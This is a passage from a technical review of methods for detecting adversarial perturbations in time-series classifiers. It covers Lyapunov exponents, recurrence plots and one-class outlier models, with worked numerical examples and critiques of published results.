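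One of their series shows how the two measures complement each other. BIM raised its sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30 and its DFA value from 0.08 to 0.11. A search procedure then undid about half of BIM's changes while keeping the label wrong, which lowered the DFA value to 0.09 but the entropy only to 0.29. SparseFool, an attack that alters as few points as possible but by any amount, changed four points. This left the entropy at 0.08 but raised the DFA value to 0.12, because a large change to one value puts a step in the running sum, which a straight line fits badly. The detector flagged all three versions, though this is a single series.

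### Lyapunov exponents

Take two copies of a system that start in almost the same state, a distance d(0) apart, and let both run. If the distance between them grows roughly as

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

then λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. Strictly, it is the long-run average growth rate for differences that start out vanishingly small. A negative exponent means that differences die out. In a steady rhythm it is zero, because one copy may stay slightly ahead of the other forever. When the exponent is positive and the system stays within bounds, the system is chaotic. A system with several variables has as many exponents as variables, since differences can grow in some directions and shrink in others.

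The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, repeatedly applies the rule x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t)) to a starting value between 0 and 1. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a small difference doubles at each step on average. Two sequences that start a millionth apart become unrelated after about 20 steps, although nothing in the rule is random.

### Estimating the exponent from a recording

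With a formula, one can run the system twice. A detector has only one recording, usually of one quantity, and has to find pairs of similar states within it. A single value doesn't identify a state, however. A pendulum passes through the same angle on its way left and on its way right. Delay embedding deals with this by combining each value with earlier ones:

v(t) = (x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …, x(t − (m − 1)τ))

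Here m is the embedding dimension and τ is the delay. Two values are enough for the pendulum, because the current and earlier angles together show which way it is swinging.

The simplest method then finds each vector's nearest neighbour, excluding vectors from almost the same moment, and follows the pair forward in time. At each step, it averages the logarithm of the distance over all pairs. If this average rises in a straight line before levelling off, the slope of the line estimates the largest exponent. Another method estimates several exponents at once. It fits a small matrix at each point to describe how nearby vectors move in the next step, and combines the matrices along the recording.

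Both methods need close neighbours, and short series have few. If a recording supplies 784 vectors with m = 10, each value lies between 0 and 1, and the vectors fill the available space evenly, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 784^(−1/10), or half the full range. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about ten billion vectors. Real signals occupy much less of the space and need far fewer vectors, but a short recording can still supply far too few. The simulated engine data used in *DODEM* include test records as short as 19 cycles, which would give only ten vectors at m = 10.

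Noise sets the smallest separation that can be used in the estimate. If the signal's range is 1 and the noise is 0.01, a separation that doubles each step can be followed for fewer than seven steps before it fills the range. With a perturbation of 0.1, it can be followed for just over three steps.

Noise can also be mistaken for chaos. In white noise with a standard deviation of 1, two values might count as neighbours because they happen to lie 0.05 apart, but the values that follow them are unrelated and typically lie about 1 apart. The distance therefore grows twentyfold in one step, which gives an apparent exponent of ln 20, or 3.0, even though the signal has no underlying rule. In a long, clean recording, the distance jumps once and then levels off if the signal is noise, whereas it climbs steadily if the signal is chaotic. The two are easy to confuse when only three steps are available.

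The generalized alignment index also tests for chaos. It is the volume of the box spanned by several small displacements from the same state, each rescaled to length 1 at every step. In a chaotic system, all the displacements turn towards the fastest-growing direction, so the box flattens and its volume falls exponentially towards zero. If the two largest exponents are 0.69 and 0, the area spanned by two displacements halves with each step. In regular motion, the volume stays roughly constant or shrinks much more slowly. The index can distinguish chaotic from regular motion sooner than a long-run average can, but computing it requires knowing how displacements evolve. This can be calculated from the system's equations if they are known. With only a recording, a detector would have to estimate it from neighbours, which has the problems already described.

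### Images read as sequences

Most tests of Lyapunov exponents as a detector use images. Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018), in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, were looking for measures that would reveal attacks on phone motion-sensor data when they realised that they could run the same calculation on images. They joined the rows of each 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset end to end into a sequence of 784 values, then estimated four exponents with an embedding dimension of 10.

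The attack was Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a small overall change that produces a chosen label. Attacked digits tended to have positive exponents where the originals had negative ones. Prabhu and colleagues trained an isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, on the exponents of 200 clean digits. On a test set of 200 clean and 100 attacked digits, it detected every attack, with a false-alarm rate of 16.5%. After they added 100 noisy but untampered digits to the training set, the false-alarm rate fell to 15%, but the detector missed one attack.

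Other attacks were harder to detect. Using only the first two exponents, the detector caught no FGSM or PGD examples. With all four, it caught every PGD example and 62% to 80% of the FGSM examples, depending on whether the attack aimed at a particular label. It caught 4% of the examples from the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only a few influential pixels. Prabhu and colleagues also trained a classifier on clean digits and four attacks and tested it on a fifth. It performed almost perfectly on every held-out attack except JSMA.

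Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2020), in *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, tested the idea on twelve attacks and three image datasets. They trained a support vector machine on the exponents of both clean and attacked images, so this was not outlier detection, and their figures are accuracies on a mix of the two. Accuracy on the digits followed the number of pixels that an attack changed:

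| Attack | Pixels changed, out of 784 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 784 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 658 | 100% |
| Spatial (small shifts and rotations) | 334 | 80% |
| Elastic-net | 110 | 74% |
| Sparse descent | 20 | 63% |
| JSMA | 18 | 62% |

Ordinary image processing could also weaken detection based on the exponents. Histogram equalisation, a contrast adjustment, lowered the accuracy for Carlini–Wagner from 100% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A gentler, local version lowered it to 85%. For PGD, accuracy stayed at 99% or above whatever the processing. It is unclear from these results how many of the equalised images still fooled the network, so some of the misses may have been harmless.

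Pedraza and colleagues suspected that entropy was involved, and tried Shannon entropy as a replacement. This is not one of the entropies from the previous section. It depends only on how often each brightness occurs, not on where, so shuffling the pixels would leave it unchanged. Averaged over attacks and types of processing, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Lyapunov exponents | Shannon entropy | Both |
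|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91% | 88% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 81% | 74% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, in grey) | 69% | 62% | 74% |

On the digits, entropy, a single number that ignores the order of the pixels, did nearly as well as four exponents meant to capture how a sequence evolves. The background of a digit is almost uniformly black, and an attack that alters most pixels fills it with slightly different greys. PGD raised the average entropy from 1.53 to 6.28. Photographs already contain many shades, so PGD raised their average entropy only from 9.58 to 9.85.

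Later work combines Lyapunov exponents with other techniques. *Leveraging AutoEncoders and chaos theory to improve adversarial example detection* (2024) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The paper includes the exponents in the loss function, the quantity that training reduces, and reports a general improvement in detection across a wide variety of attacks.

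### From images back to time series

These results are weak evidence about time series such as heartbeats or meter readings, because the pixels in a flattened image are not ordered in time. Flattening by rows places the last pixel of one row just before the first pixel of the next, which is at the opposite edge of the picture. Flattening by columns would give a different sequence with different exponents. No physical rule determines each pixel from the one before it, so it isn't clear what the exponents describe.

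The attacks were also larger than those usually used on the UCR archive. Pedraza and colleagues let FGSM, BIM and PGD change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Few sensor recordings have a background as clean as an MNIST digit's. Recordings with constant fine variation are more like the photographs, on which accuracy was lowest.

Two of the findings probably carry over to time series, because they don't depend on the input being an image. An attack that alters few values has little effect on the exponents, and SparseFool caused a time-series classifier to make an error by altering only four points. Routine processing can also remove the traces a detector relies on. ECGs are commonly filtered and baseline-corrected, just as photographs are commonly adjusted for contrast.

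There is little direct evidence from time series. *DODEM* computes a Lyapunov exponent from sensor readings, but as one of 37 features. Three others are sample entropy, DFA and the Hurst exponent, which measures long-term memory and overlaps with DFA's scaling exponent. The results are for all the features together, so the Lyapunov exponent's contribution, if any, is unknown.

### Are adversarial inputs chaotic?

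*DODEM* gives two reasons for using these measures. Perturbations add complexity to a signal, and they are "seemingly chaotic", so measures of chaos may reveal them. Pedraza and colleagues focus on the classifier instead of the signal. They argue that deep networks behave like chaotic systems, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output.

The claim about the classifier can be explained without chaos. In the first section's linear example, many small aligned changes add up without any exponential growth. Deeper networks are more complicated. *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats the network as a dynamical system and measures how fast small random changes to a picture grow. Across 8,733 images, the exponents varied widely, and some were negative, meaning the change shrank. A long-run growth rate is also an awkward measure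 for a network, which has a fixed number of layers. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) instead uses exponents over a limited time, for networks defined by a differential equation.

Exponents of this kind describe how sensitive the classifier is, whereas the ones Prabhu and Pedraza computed come from the input alone and would be the same for any classifier. A sensitive network can misclassify even a smooth signal. Pedraza and colleagues suggest applying chaos theory to the network's internal representation in future work.

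An adversarial perturbation is closer to measurement noise than to chaos. In a chaotic system, a rule turns each state into the next, and small differences grow over time. A perturbation added to a recording does not affect later values. If the attacker raises the tenth value by 0.1, the eleventh is still whatever the sensor measured, unless the attacker changes that too. The perturbation comes from the classifier's gradient, and its irregularity reflects the network's weights rather than how the recorded heart or engine changes over time.

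DFA also cannot distinguish the chaotic logistic map from white noise, because values from both are uncorrelated and give a scaling exponent of 0.5. Sample entropy is high for white noise, even though no deterministic rule produces it. A rise in either measure shows added irregularity, but not whether a deterministic rule produced it. One way to check for such a rule is to compare the signal with surrogates, which are randomised copies that keep simple properties such as the spread of values. If the surrogates score the same, the measure gives no evidence of chaos.

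An outlier detector can work even if adversarial series are not chaotic. Calling them chaotic is misleading if it implies that irregularity is part of what makes an input adversarial, because smooth perturbations can also fool a classifier.

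## Recurrence plots: finding tampering in an image of the signal

The recurrence plot also comes from nonlinear dynamics. It is a square image that shows how close a signal's value at each time is to its value at every other time. *Recurrence Plots of Dynamical Systems* (Eckmann, Oliffson Kamphorst and Ruelle, 1987) introduced the method as a visual aid for studying long recordings. In data from one experiment, the plot showed slow oscillations that an earlier analysis had missed. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's detector looks for tampering by measuring the plot's fine texture with image-processing tools.

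### From a series to an image

For example, a series might have the four values 0.0, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.1. The entry in row t and column u of its recurrence plot is the distance |x(t) − x(u)|. The arrows in the table show how the entries change when an attacker raises the second value from 0.6 to 0.7.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.6 |
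| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

Only row 2 and column 2 change, each entry by 0.1, except the entry on the diagonal, which stays 0 because it is the distance between a value and itself. In a series of T values, altering one value changes 2(T − 1) of the T² entries, and the changed entries form a cross.

An attack such as FGSM alters almost every value, so the crosses overlap. The difference between x(t) and x(u) changes by η(t) − η(u). If the attack moved both values in the same direction, their distance stays the same. If it moved them in opposite directions, the distance grows or shrinks by 0.2, twice the budget, provided the values started at least 0.2 apart. If the signs were random, about half the entries would stay the same, a quarter would grow and a quarter would shrink. This produces a plaid pattern of small bright and dark patches, which Abdu-Aguye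 and Nandakumar describe as local artefacts.

A smooth perturbation leaves a fainter texture in the plot. If η barely changes from one step to the next, neighbouring entries change by nearly the same amount, and no small patches appear. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the plot.

### Thresholds and recurrence quantification

Eckmann and colleagues drew their plots in black and white, with a dot wherever two states were close. They compared delay-embedded vectors instead of single values, and widened the radius around each vector until it had at least ten neighbours. Marwan, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence Plots for the Analysis of Complex Systems*, use one fixed threshold for the whole plot. The tampering detector uses raw distances. Marwan and colleagues note that an image of raw distances is not strictly a recurrence plot and might be better called a "distance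 plot".

A threshold can hide tampering. With a threshold of 0.2, the four-value series has the same single recurrence, between steps 1 and 4, before and after the attack. Marwan and colleagues cite a rule that the threshold should be at least five times the standard deviation of the measurement noise, so that noise does not distort the plot. A perturbation of ±0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so treating it as noise under this rule would require a threshold of at least 0.5. That suits a physicist studying the underlying system, but a tampering detector needs the perturbation to show up in the plot.

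Recurrence quantification analysis turns the black-and-white plot into numbers. The recurrence rate is the share of the plot that is black. Other measures use diagonal lines, which appear when two stretches of the signal stay close for several steps. Determinism is the share of black points that lie on diagonals of at least a chosen length. Further measures include the average, maximum, and entropy of the diagonal lengths. A periodic signal gives long, unbroken diagonals, while random noise gives mostly isolated points.

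An attack can move these measures in unexpected directions. In the twelve-step series from the entropy section, with its tolerance of about 0.19 as the threshold, 14 of the 66 pairs of values match before the attack. Six of those matches form a diagonal that links the first cycle to the second, and the other eight are isolated. The attack removes all the isolated matches and the diagonal's match at the peak, leaving lines of three and two points. The recurrence rate, excluding the main diagonal, falls from 21% to 8%. Determinism, counting lines of two points or more, rises from 43% to 100%. On its own, that rise would suggest that the attack had made the signal more predictable, although its sample entropy also rose.

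### Opening and closing

The detector of Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar works in five steps.

1. Compute the distance plot.
2. Make two more versions of it, one by morphological opening and one by morphological closing.
3. Normalise the local contrast of all three images.
4. Fit a curve with two parameters to the pixel values of each image.
5. Pass the resulting six numbers to a one-class SVM, which learns the boundary around clean examples.

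Opening and closing are standard ways to clean up an image. Opening replaces each pixel with the smallest value in a small window around it, then replaces each pixel of the result with the largest value in its window. This removes bright specks narrower than the window and leaves larger bright areas mostly unchanged. Closing takes the largest value first and then the smallest, which fills in small dark specks. In a distance plot, an attack can create a bright speck by pushing two values apart, or a dark one by bringing them together.

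The table shows both operations applied to one row of the plot for the flat stretch from the first section. The row holds each value's distance from the value at step 1. The table uses a window three steps wide, but the detector slides a two-dimensional window over the whole image.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
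| Clean, opened | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Clean, closed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Attacked, opened | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Attacked, closed | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Neither opening nor closing changes any clean entry by more than 0.01. In the attacked row, opening removes both peaks and closing spreads them across the row. Clean plots should change little because a smooth signal gives bright and dark areas wider than the window. Tampering adds narrower detail.

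Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar describe opening as suppressing the perturbation and closing as amplifying it. This description fits flat stretches of the signal, where the values start so close together that an attack mostly pushes them apart. Elsewhere, bright and dark specks are about equally common, and opening removes only the bright ones while closing removes only the dark ones.

Opening and closing are of little use on slopes. In a stretch that rises at every step, the distance between two values grows steadily with the time between them. The operations don't change this pattern, except near the edges and the main diagonal of the image. The steep stretch from the first section still rises at every step after the attack, so the operations affect the clean and attacked versions in much the same way. The only remaining evidence of the attack is the uneven size of the steps, which may still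 show up in the texture of the plot.

A clean signal can also change a lot. The main peak of a heartbeat lasts about a tenth of a second, and at a low sampling rate it may be narrower than the window. Opening would then remove the bright bands that the peak produces in the plot. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar found that datasets respond differently to the two operations. They therefore give the normality model the numbers from all three images, rather than the differences between them, so that it can learn how each dataset normally responds. They do not state the window's size or shape, which determine what counts as a small detail.

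### From three images to six numbers

The normalisation subtracts from each pixel the weighted average μ of the 7-by-7 block around it, and divides by the block's standard deviation σ plus a constant:

R′(t, u) = (R(t, u) − μ(t, u)) / (σ(t, u) + 1)

This step comes from research on image quality. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) used the statistics of brightness values normalised this way to measure how unnatural a photograph looked after distortion.

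The constant 1 has a larger effect on a distance plot than on a photograph. In a photograph with brightness from 0 to 255, adding 1 to σ usually makes little difference. In a series scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the distances within a flat stretch might vary by 0.01 when clean and by 0.1 after an attack. Their normalised spreads are then about 0.01 and 0.09. Without the constant, both would be about 1, and the detector could not use the difference in size.

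The detector then fits a generalised Gaussian, a family of bell-like curves, to the normalised values z of each image:

p(z) ∝ exp(−(|z| / α)^β)

The exponent β sets the shape. A value of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, a value of 1 gives a sharper peak with heavier tails, and large values give a flat top. Together with β, the scale α determines the variance γ. The detector keeps β and γ for each of the three images, which makes six numbers. (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar call β a mean, but the standard form of this fit gives a shape and a variance. A mean would carry little information once the detector has subtracted the local averages.)

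The proposal for recordings with several channels is to compute six numbers for each channel and join them into one list. That list would not include the correlation between channels, which covariance entropy was designed to measure.

### Results on the UCR archive

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested the detector on all 85 datasets in the 2015 edition of the UCR archive, with attacks computed against a residual network, a common type of deep classifier. They took the FGSM and BIM versions of the data from earlier work and generated the MIM and PGD versions themselves, five times for each dataset. The budget was 0.1 for all four attacks. For MIM and PGD, they cut the step size from 0.05 to 0.01 to make the attacks subtler. With ten steps of 0.01 from the clean series, a value moves by the full 0.1 only if every step goes in the same direction, so many values probably moved by less.

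For all four attacks, the recurrence detector ranked above random guessing and the 2020 detector of Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, which uses sample entropy and DFA. But the paper reports only average ranks across datasets, not detection rates or false-alarm rates. Ranks show how consistently one detector beats another, but not by how much. A detector ranks one place above a rival with 60% accuracy whether its own accuracy is 61% or 95%.

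The 2020 detector also produced unusable measures on 13 of the 85 datasets, possibly in part because sample entropy was undefined. The recurrence detector worked on every dataset, which is a practical advantage, but the paper does not explain how those 13 datasets were scored in the ranking. If they counted as losses for the older detector, they account for part of the gap.

Another comparison kept the recurrence plot but tested nine alternatives to the six numbers. Four were standard descriptors of image texture computed from the plot alone, and four were the same descriptors computed from the plot together with its opened and closed versions. The ninth was a set of 13 measures from recurrence quantification analysis. The six numbers ranked above all nine. Recurrence quantification may have done worse because its threshold discards small changes in distance.

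One of the texture descriptors ranked above the 2020 detector, and some others came close. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar attribute this to the image being more informative than the one-dimensional signal. However, each entry in the plot comes from two of the series' values, so the plot adds no information, but it does make comparisons between distant times available to simple image measures.

### The cost of a square image

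Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar timed the computation of the measures on a laptop, using 20 series from each dataset and repeating the test five times. The recurrence detector was 3.65 times as fast as the 2020 detector on average, and up to 7 times as fast. On the longest series, with 2,709 time steps, it was slower, taking about 1.6 times as long as the older detector.

The slowdown comes from the size of the plot, which grows with the square of the series' length. A series of 100 steps gives 10,000 entries, and one of 2,709 steps gives 7.3 million. The detector has to filter three images of that size. In its simplest form, sample entropy also compares every pair of templates, but it only keeps a running count of matches instead of storing an image.

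Longer recordings make the problem worse. A 30-second heartbeat recording with 300 readings per second has 9,000 steps, so its recurrence plot has 81 million entries, eleven times as many as for the longest series in the test. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar suggest processing the three images in parallel, which would save time but not reduce the amount of computation. Splitting a recording into ten windows would cut the entries to a tenth but lose all comparisons between windows. *Trends in recurrence analysis of dynamical systems* (Marwan and Kraemer, 2024) lists faster computation among the past decade's important advances in recurrence analysis, so the plots may become quicker to compute.

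### Is it tampering or noise?

Random noise also puts specks in a recurrence plot. In the noise test from the first section, noisy series formed their own cluster. That test sensibly used the same signal-to-noise ratio for noise and tampering, so the detector could not separate them by average power alone.

Noise and tampering still differed in how far they moved each value. FGSM moves almost every value by exactly 0.1, whereas Gaussian noise of the same power moves some values by 0.01 and others by 0.25. The shape parameter β responds to such differences, so the clusters may reflect two distributions of step sizes rather than anything specific to an attack on a classifier. A stricter control would add or subtract 0.1 at random, so that the noise differed from FGSM only in its pattern of signs.

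The noise test covered two of the 85 datasets, BeetleFly and 50words. BeetleFly is an easy case for detection. Kim and colleagues used entropy and DFA to tell clean series from FGSM-altered ones, and their accuracy on BeetleFly was between 0.90 and 1.00, depending on the classifier under attack. On ECG200, a set of heartbeats, it was between 0.50 and 0.68. The noise test might have looked less convincing on datasets like ECG200.

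Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar also judged the separation by eye, on a two-dimensional map of the six measures. They made the map with Isomap, which reduces the number of dimensions while trying to preserve distances along the surface where the points lie. Separate clusters on such a map show that the measures contain some information about the type of disturbance, but not where the one-class SVM's boundary would fall. The paper does not report how many noisy series the detector flagged.

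### Attackers who know about the plot

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and left subtler attacks, such as Carlini–Wagner, to future work. The detector has no obvious protection against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could compute at least approximate gradients through the local averages, maxima and minima, and so could try to keep the six numbers normal while changing the classifier's label.

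The same two researchers, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, soon turned to purification. In *On the Effects of Filtering Methods on Adversarial Timeseries Data* (2023), they tested four simple filters on five datasets to see whether filtering could work as a defence.

Abdu-Aguye's doctoral thesis, *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification* (2025), again reports that the recurrence detector significantly outperforms the earlier state of the art, but gives its average speed advantage as 5 times instead of 3.65. He cites the limitations of detection as his reason for developing FeMPure, a small network that repairs the distortions an attack causes in the classifier's internal features. According to the thesis abstract, FeMPure was tested against attackers who know about the defence, and it compares well with leading methods at detecting adversarial series.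 The abstract mentions no tests of the recurrence detector against such attackers.

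## One-class models: from measures to a decision

A one-class model, trained only on clean signals, turns a series' measures into a score, which the detector uses to decide whether to flag the series. The choice of model can greatly affect detection performance. On simulated aircraft-engine data, *DODEM* fed the same 37 features to two one-class models. One averaged 89% and the other 63% on the F2 score, which weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms.

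### The one-class support vector machine

An ordinary support vector machine separates two labelled groups. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues extended it to unlabelled data in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001). They wanted to find a simple region that new points from the same source would rarely fall outside, with the user deciding in advance how rarely.

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the lists of measures for n clean training series. The method solves this problem:

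minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) · Σ ξᵢ

subject to w · Φ(zᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The function Φ maps each list to a space with many more dimensions. There, a flat surface with direction w and offset ρ separates the clean series from the origin. The first two terms move the surface away from the origin and towards the data, which leaves little room on the clean side. A series may fall on the wrong side, but it then adds its shortfall ξᵢ to the total. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily shortfalls count.

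Nobody has to compute Φ, because the solution needs only a kernel, a formula for how similar two lists are. The radial kernel is

k(z, z′) = exp(−g · ‖z − z′‖²)

The similarity k(zᵢ, z) equals 1 when the two lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if g is large. The score of a new series is Σ αᵢ · k(zᵢ, z), and the detector flags the series if its score is below ρ. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). Training series well inside the boundary have a weight of 0, so the score is a weighted average of the new series' similarity to the clean series on or beyond the boundary.

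A training series outside the boundary always has the largest allowed weight. With 100 training series and ν = 0.1, that weight is 0.1, and since the weights add up to 1, at most ten series can have it. So ν is an upper bound on the share of training series outside the boundary. It doesn't directly limit the share of new clean series outside, although the two shares are close in large samples.

*DODEM* instead describes the one-class SVM as the smallest sphere that encloses the data. With a radial kernel, the two descriptions give the same boundary, because Φ then places every series at the same distance from the origin.

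### How the boundary forms

Suppose a detector measures only sample entropy and fluctuation, and rescales each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without rescaling, a measure that ranges from 0 to 2 would outweigh one that ranges from 0 to 0.1. Four clean series lie at the corners of a square: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). By symmetry, each has a weight of ¼, and the boundary passes through all four.

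A common rule sets g to 1 / (number of measures × their variance), which gives 0.5 here. The table compares this with a narrower kernel, g = 2.

| New series | Entropy | Fluctuation | Score, g = 0.5 | Score, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean series | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| Weak attack | 1.5 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.152 |
| Strong attack | 3 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.0001 |
| *Threshold ρ* | | | *0.322* | *0.250* |

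With g = 0.5, the boundary is a single rounded shape, and the detector accepts a series with average measures and flags both attacks. With g = 2, the boundary splits into four tiny separate shapes, one at each training series, and the detector flags even the average series. All four training series lie on the boundary in both cases, so checking the detector on them would not reveal the problem.

### Three other ways to score an outlier

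The Mahalanobis distance is the simplest alternative. It needs only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the clean measures:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

D² is the squared distance from the mean, adjusted for how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together. Suppose entropy and fluctuation have a correlation of 0.8 in clean signals. A series 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measures has D² = 2.5, while one 1.5 above on entropy and 1.5 below on fluctuation has D² = 22.5. If the clean measures follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 1% of clean series have D² above 9.2, so a threshold there would pass the first series and flag the second.

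The distance suits clean data that form a single oval cloud. It can work with little data if there are few measures. With the 37 measures in *DODEM*, the defender needs at least 38 clean series for the matrix to have an inverse, and many more for that inverse to be reliable.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of clean data around a new point with the density around its nearest clean neighbours. To find the density at a point, the method takes the distance to each of the point's k nearest clean neighbours, or the neighbour's distance to its own k-th neighbour if that is larger, and divides 1 by the average of these distances. The LOF is the neighbours' average density divided by the new point's density, so a score near 1 is ordinary and a much larger one is suspicious.

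The local outlier factor (LOF) suits clean data with several groups of different densities. Suppose the series in one group are about 0.1 apart and those in another are about 1 apart. A new series 0.5 from its neighbours in the tight group has an LOF of about 5, while one that is 1 from its neighbours in the loose group has an LOF of about 1. No single distance limit could flag the first and pass the second. But k, the number of neighbours used, needs to be smaller than the smallest group, or members of that group will have distant neighbours and look like outliers.

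An isolation forest, which Prabhu and colleagues used on Lyapunov exponents, builds many random trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen measure until every series is alone. Unusual series tend to be isolated in fewer splits. If a series takes h splits on average, its score is 2^(−h/c), where c is the typical number of splits and depends on the sample size. For 256 series, c is about 10.2, so a series isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76 and one that takes the typical number scores 0.5.

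The forest handles large datasets and many measures well, and it needs no rescaling because it uses no distances. But each split uses only one measure, so an odd combination of ordinary values, like the series at (1.5, −1.5), is harder to detect with the forest than with the Mahalanobis distance.

### Setting a threshold without any attacks

A defender can control false alarms using only clean data. The defender trains the model on some clean series, scores others held back from training, and uses their scores to set the threshold. If the defender holds back 99 clean series and sets the threshold at their most unusual score, the next clean series has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it. This holds for any of the models above, because each of the 100 series is equally likely to be the most unusual. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would require 999 held-back series.

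Some UCR datasets have only about 20 training series. With so few, many detectors reuse the training scores to set the threshold. Several software libraries have a setting called contamination, which places the threshold so that a chosen share of the training series falls outside it. With 20 series and a contamination of 0.1, the threshold depends on the two or three most unusual recordings, and if one of them was made with a loose electrode, it could move the threshold a long way.

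A defender who has only clean data can't tell how many attacks a threshold will catch. *DODEM* tried the same six values, from 0.001 to 0.2, for the one-class SVM's ν and LOF's contamination, and reported the best F2 score for each test. A defender without attacks could not have chosen the best values, so the averages of 89% for LOF and 63% for the one-class SVM are optimistic.

The F2 score also depends on how common attacks are. On one of the engine datasets, LOF scored 78% when 1% of the test data were adversarial and 98% when 20% were. *DODEM* concludes that scarce attacks are harder to recognise, but a detector that caught every attack and flagged 1.4% of clean inputs in both cases would score 78% and 99%.

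### When clean signals drift or come in several classes

A threshold based on past clean data keeps its false-alarm rate only while the clean signals stay the same. Suppose clean entropy values follow a bell curve and a detector flags the top 10%. If their average rises by half a standard deviation, because a sensor ages or the season changes, the false-alarm rate rises to 22%. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the rate reaches 39%. The proportional increase is larger for a stricter threshold, where the same rise of one standard deviation takes the rate from 1% to 9%.

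The defender can retrain the detector on recent data, but only if those data contain no adversarial series. Otherwise, an attacker whose series pass the detector would help define what counts as normal, and could widen the boundary a little with each update.

Mahalanobis distance can also miss attacks when the training data pools several classes. Suppose healthy recordings have entropies around 0.2 and diseased ones around 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attack that raises a healthy recording's entropy from 0.2 to 0.6 moves it to the mean of the pooled data, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero. LOF or a one-class SVM with a fairly narrow kernel could leave the gap between the classes outside the boundary.

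Another solution is a separate model for each class. The detector doesn't know a new recording's true class, but it can use the label that the classifier assigned. If an attack makes the classifier label a healthy recording as diseased, the detector compares an entropy near 0.2 with the diseased average of 1.0 and flags the mismatch. That would work even if the attack left the entropy unchanged, provided the measures differ between classes. It would also flag recordings that the classifier mislabels without an attack. Each model would also have less training data. The 50words dataset, for example, has 450 training series for 50 classes, an average of nine per class.

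Varied operating conditions made detection harder on the engine data. *DODEM*'s LOF detector reached an F2 score of 100% on the simplest of the four datasets, which had one operating condition and one type of fault, but only 80% on the dataset with six conditions and two types of fault. LOF's tolerance of uneven groups may explain part of its lead over the one-class SVM, but not all of it, because LOF also led on the dataset with a single condition.

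### The 2020 entropy-and-fluctuation detector

Abdu-Aguye and colleagues built the first time-series detector of this kind by fitting a one-class SVM to the sample entropy and DFA values of clean training series. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar copied its configuration for their recurrence detector and give the settings as a radial kernel, a value of g based on the variance, and a contamination of 0.1.

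The 2020 detector was tested on three mixtures of unseen series, with the same FGSM and BIM series as in the later tests of the recurrence detector. Two mixtures had equal numbers of clean and attacked series, one with FGSM and the other with BIM, and the third had equal numbers of clean, FGSM and BIM series. Accuracy on these mixtures reached 97% on the best dataset. Even if every error there was a false alarm, the detector flagged at most 6% of the clean series in the first two mixtures and 9% in the third. Both shares are below the tenth of series it had left outside in training.

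It is less clear how typical that result was. The original abstract mentions promising performance on "several datasets". Kim and colleagues likewise credit the detector with over 90% on several datasets, but Santana, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks*, give the claimed figure as 90% on most.

Results exist for only 72 of the 85 UCR datasets because the measures were unusable on the other 13. Treating every series without a valid entropy as an outlier would catch tampering that destroys all the matches, but it would cause constant false alarms on datasets where clean series also lack a valid entropy.

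### Detecting attacks on solar-power forecasts

Santana and colleagues applied the same approach to forecasting. They used output data recorded every 15 minutes from a 1,020-panel solar plant at the State University of Londrina in Brazil. They tested two networks: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the series step by step, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters across it. The attacker didn't know either network, so it computed FGSM perturbations on a simple substitute model.

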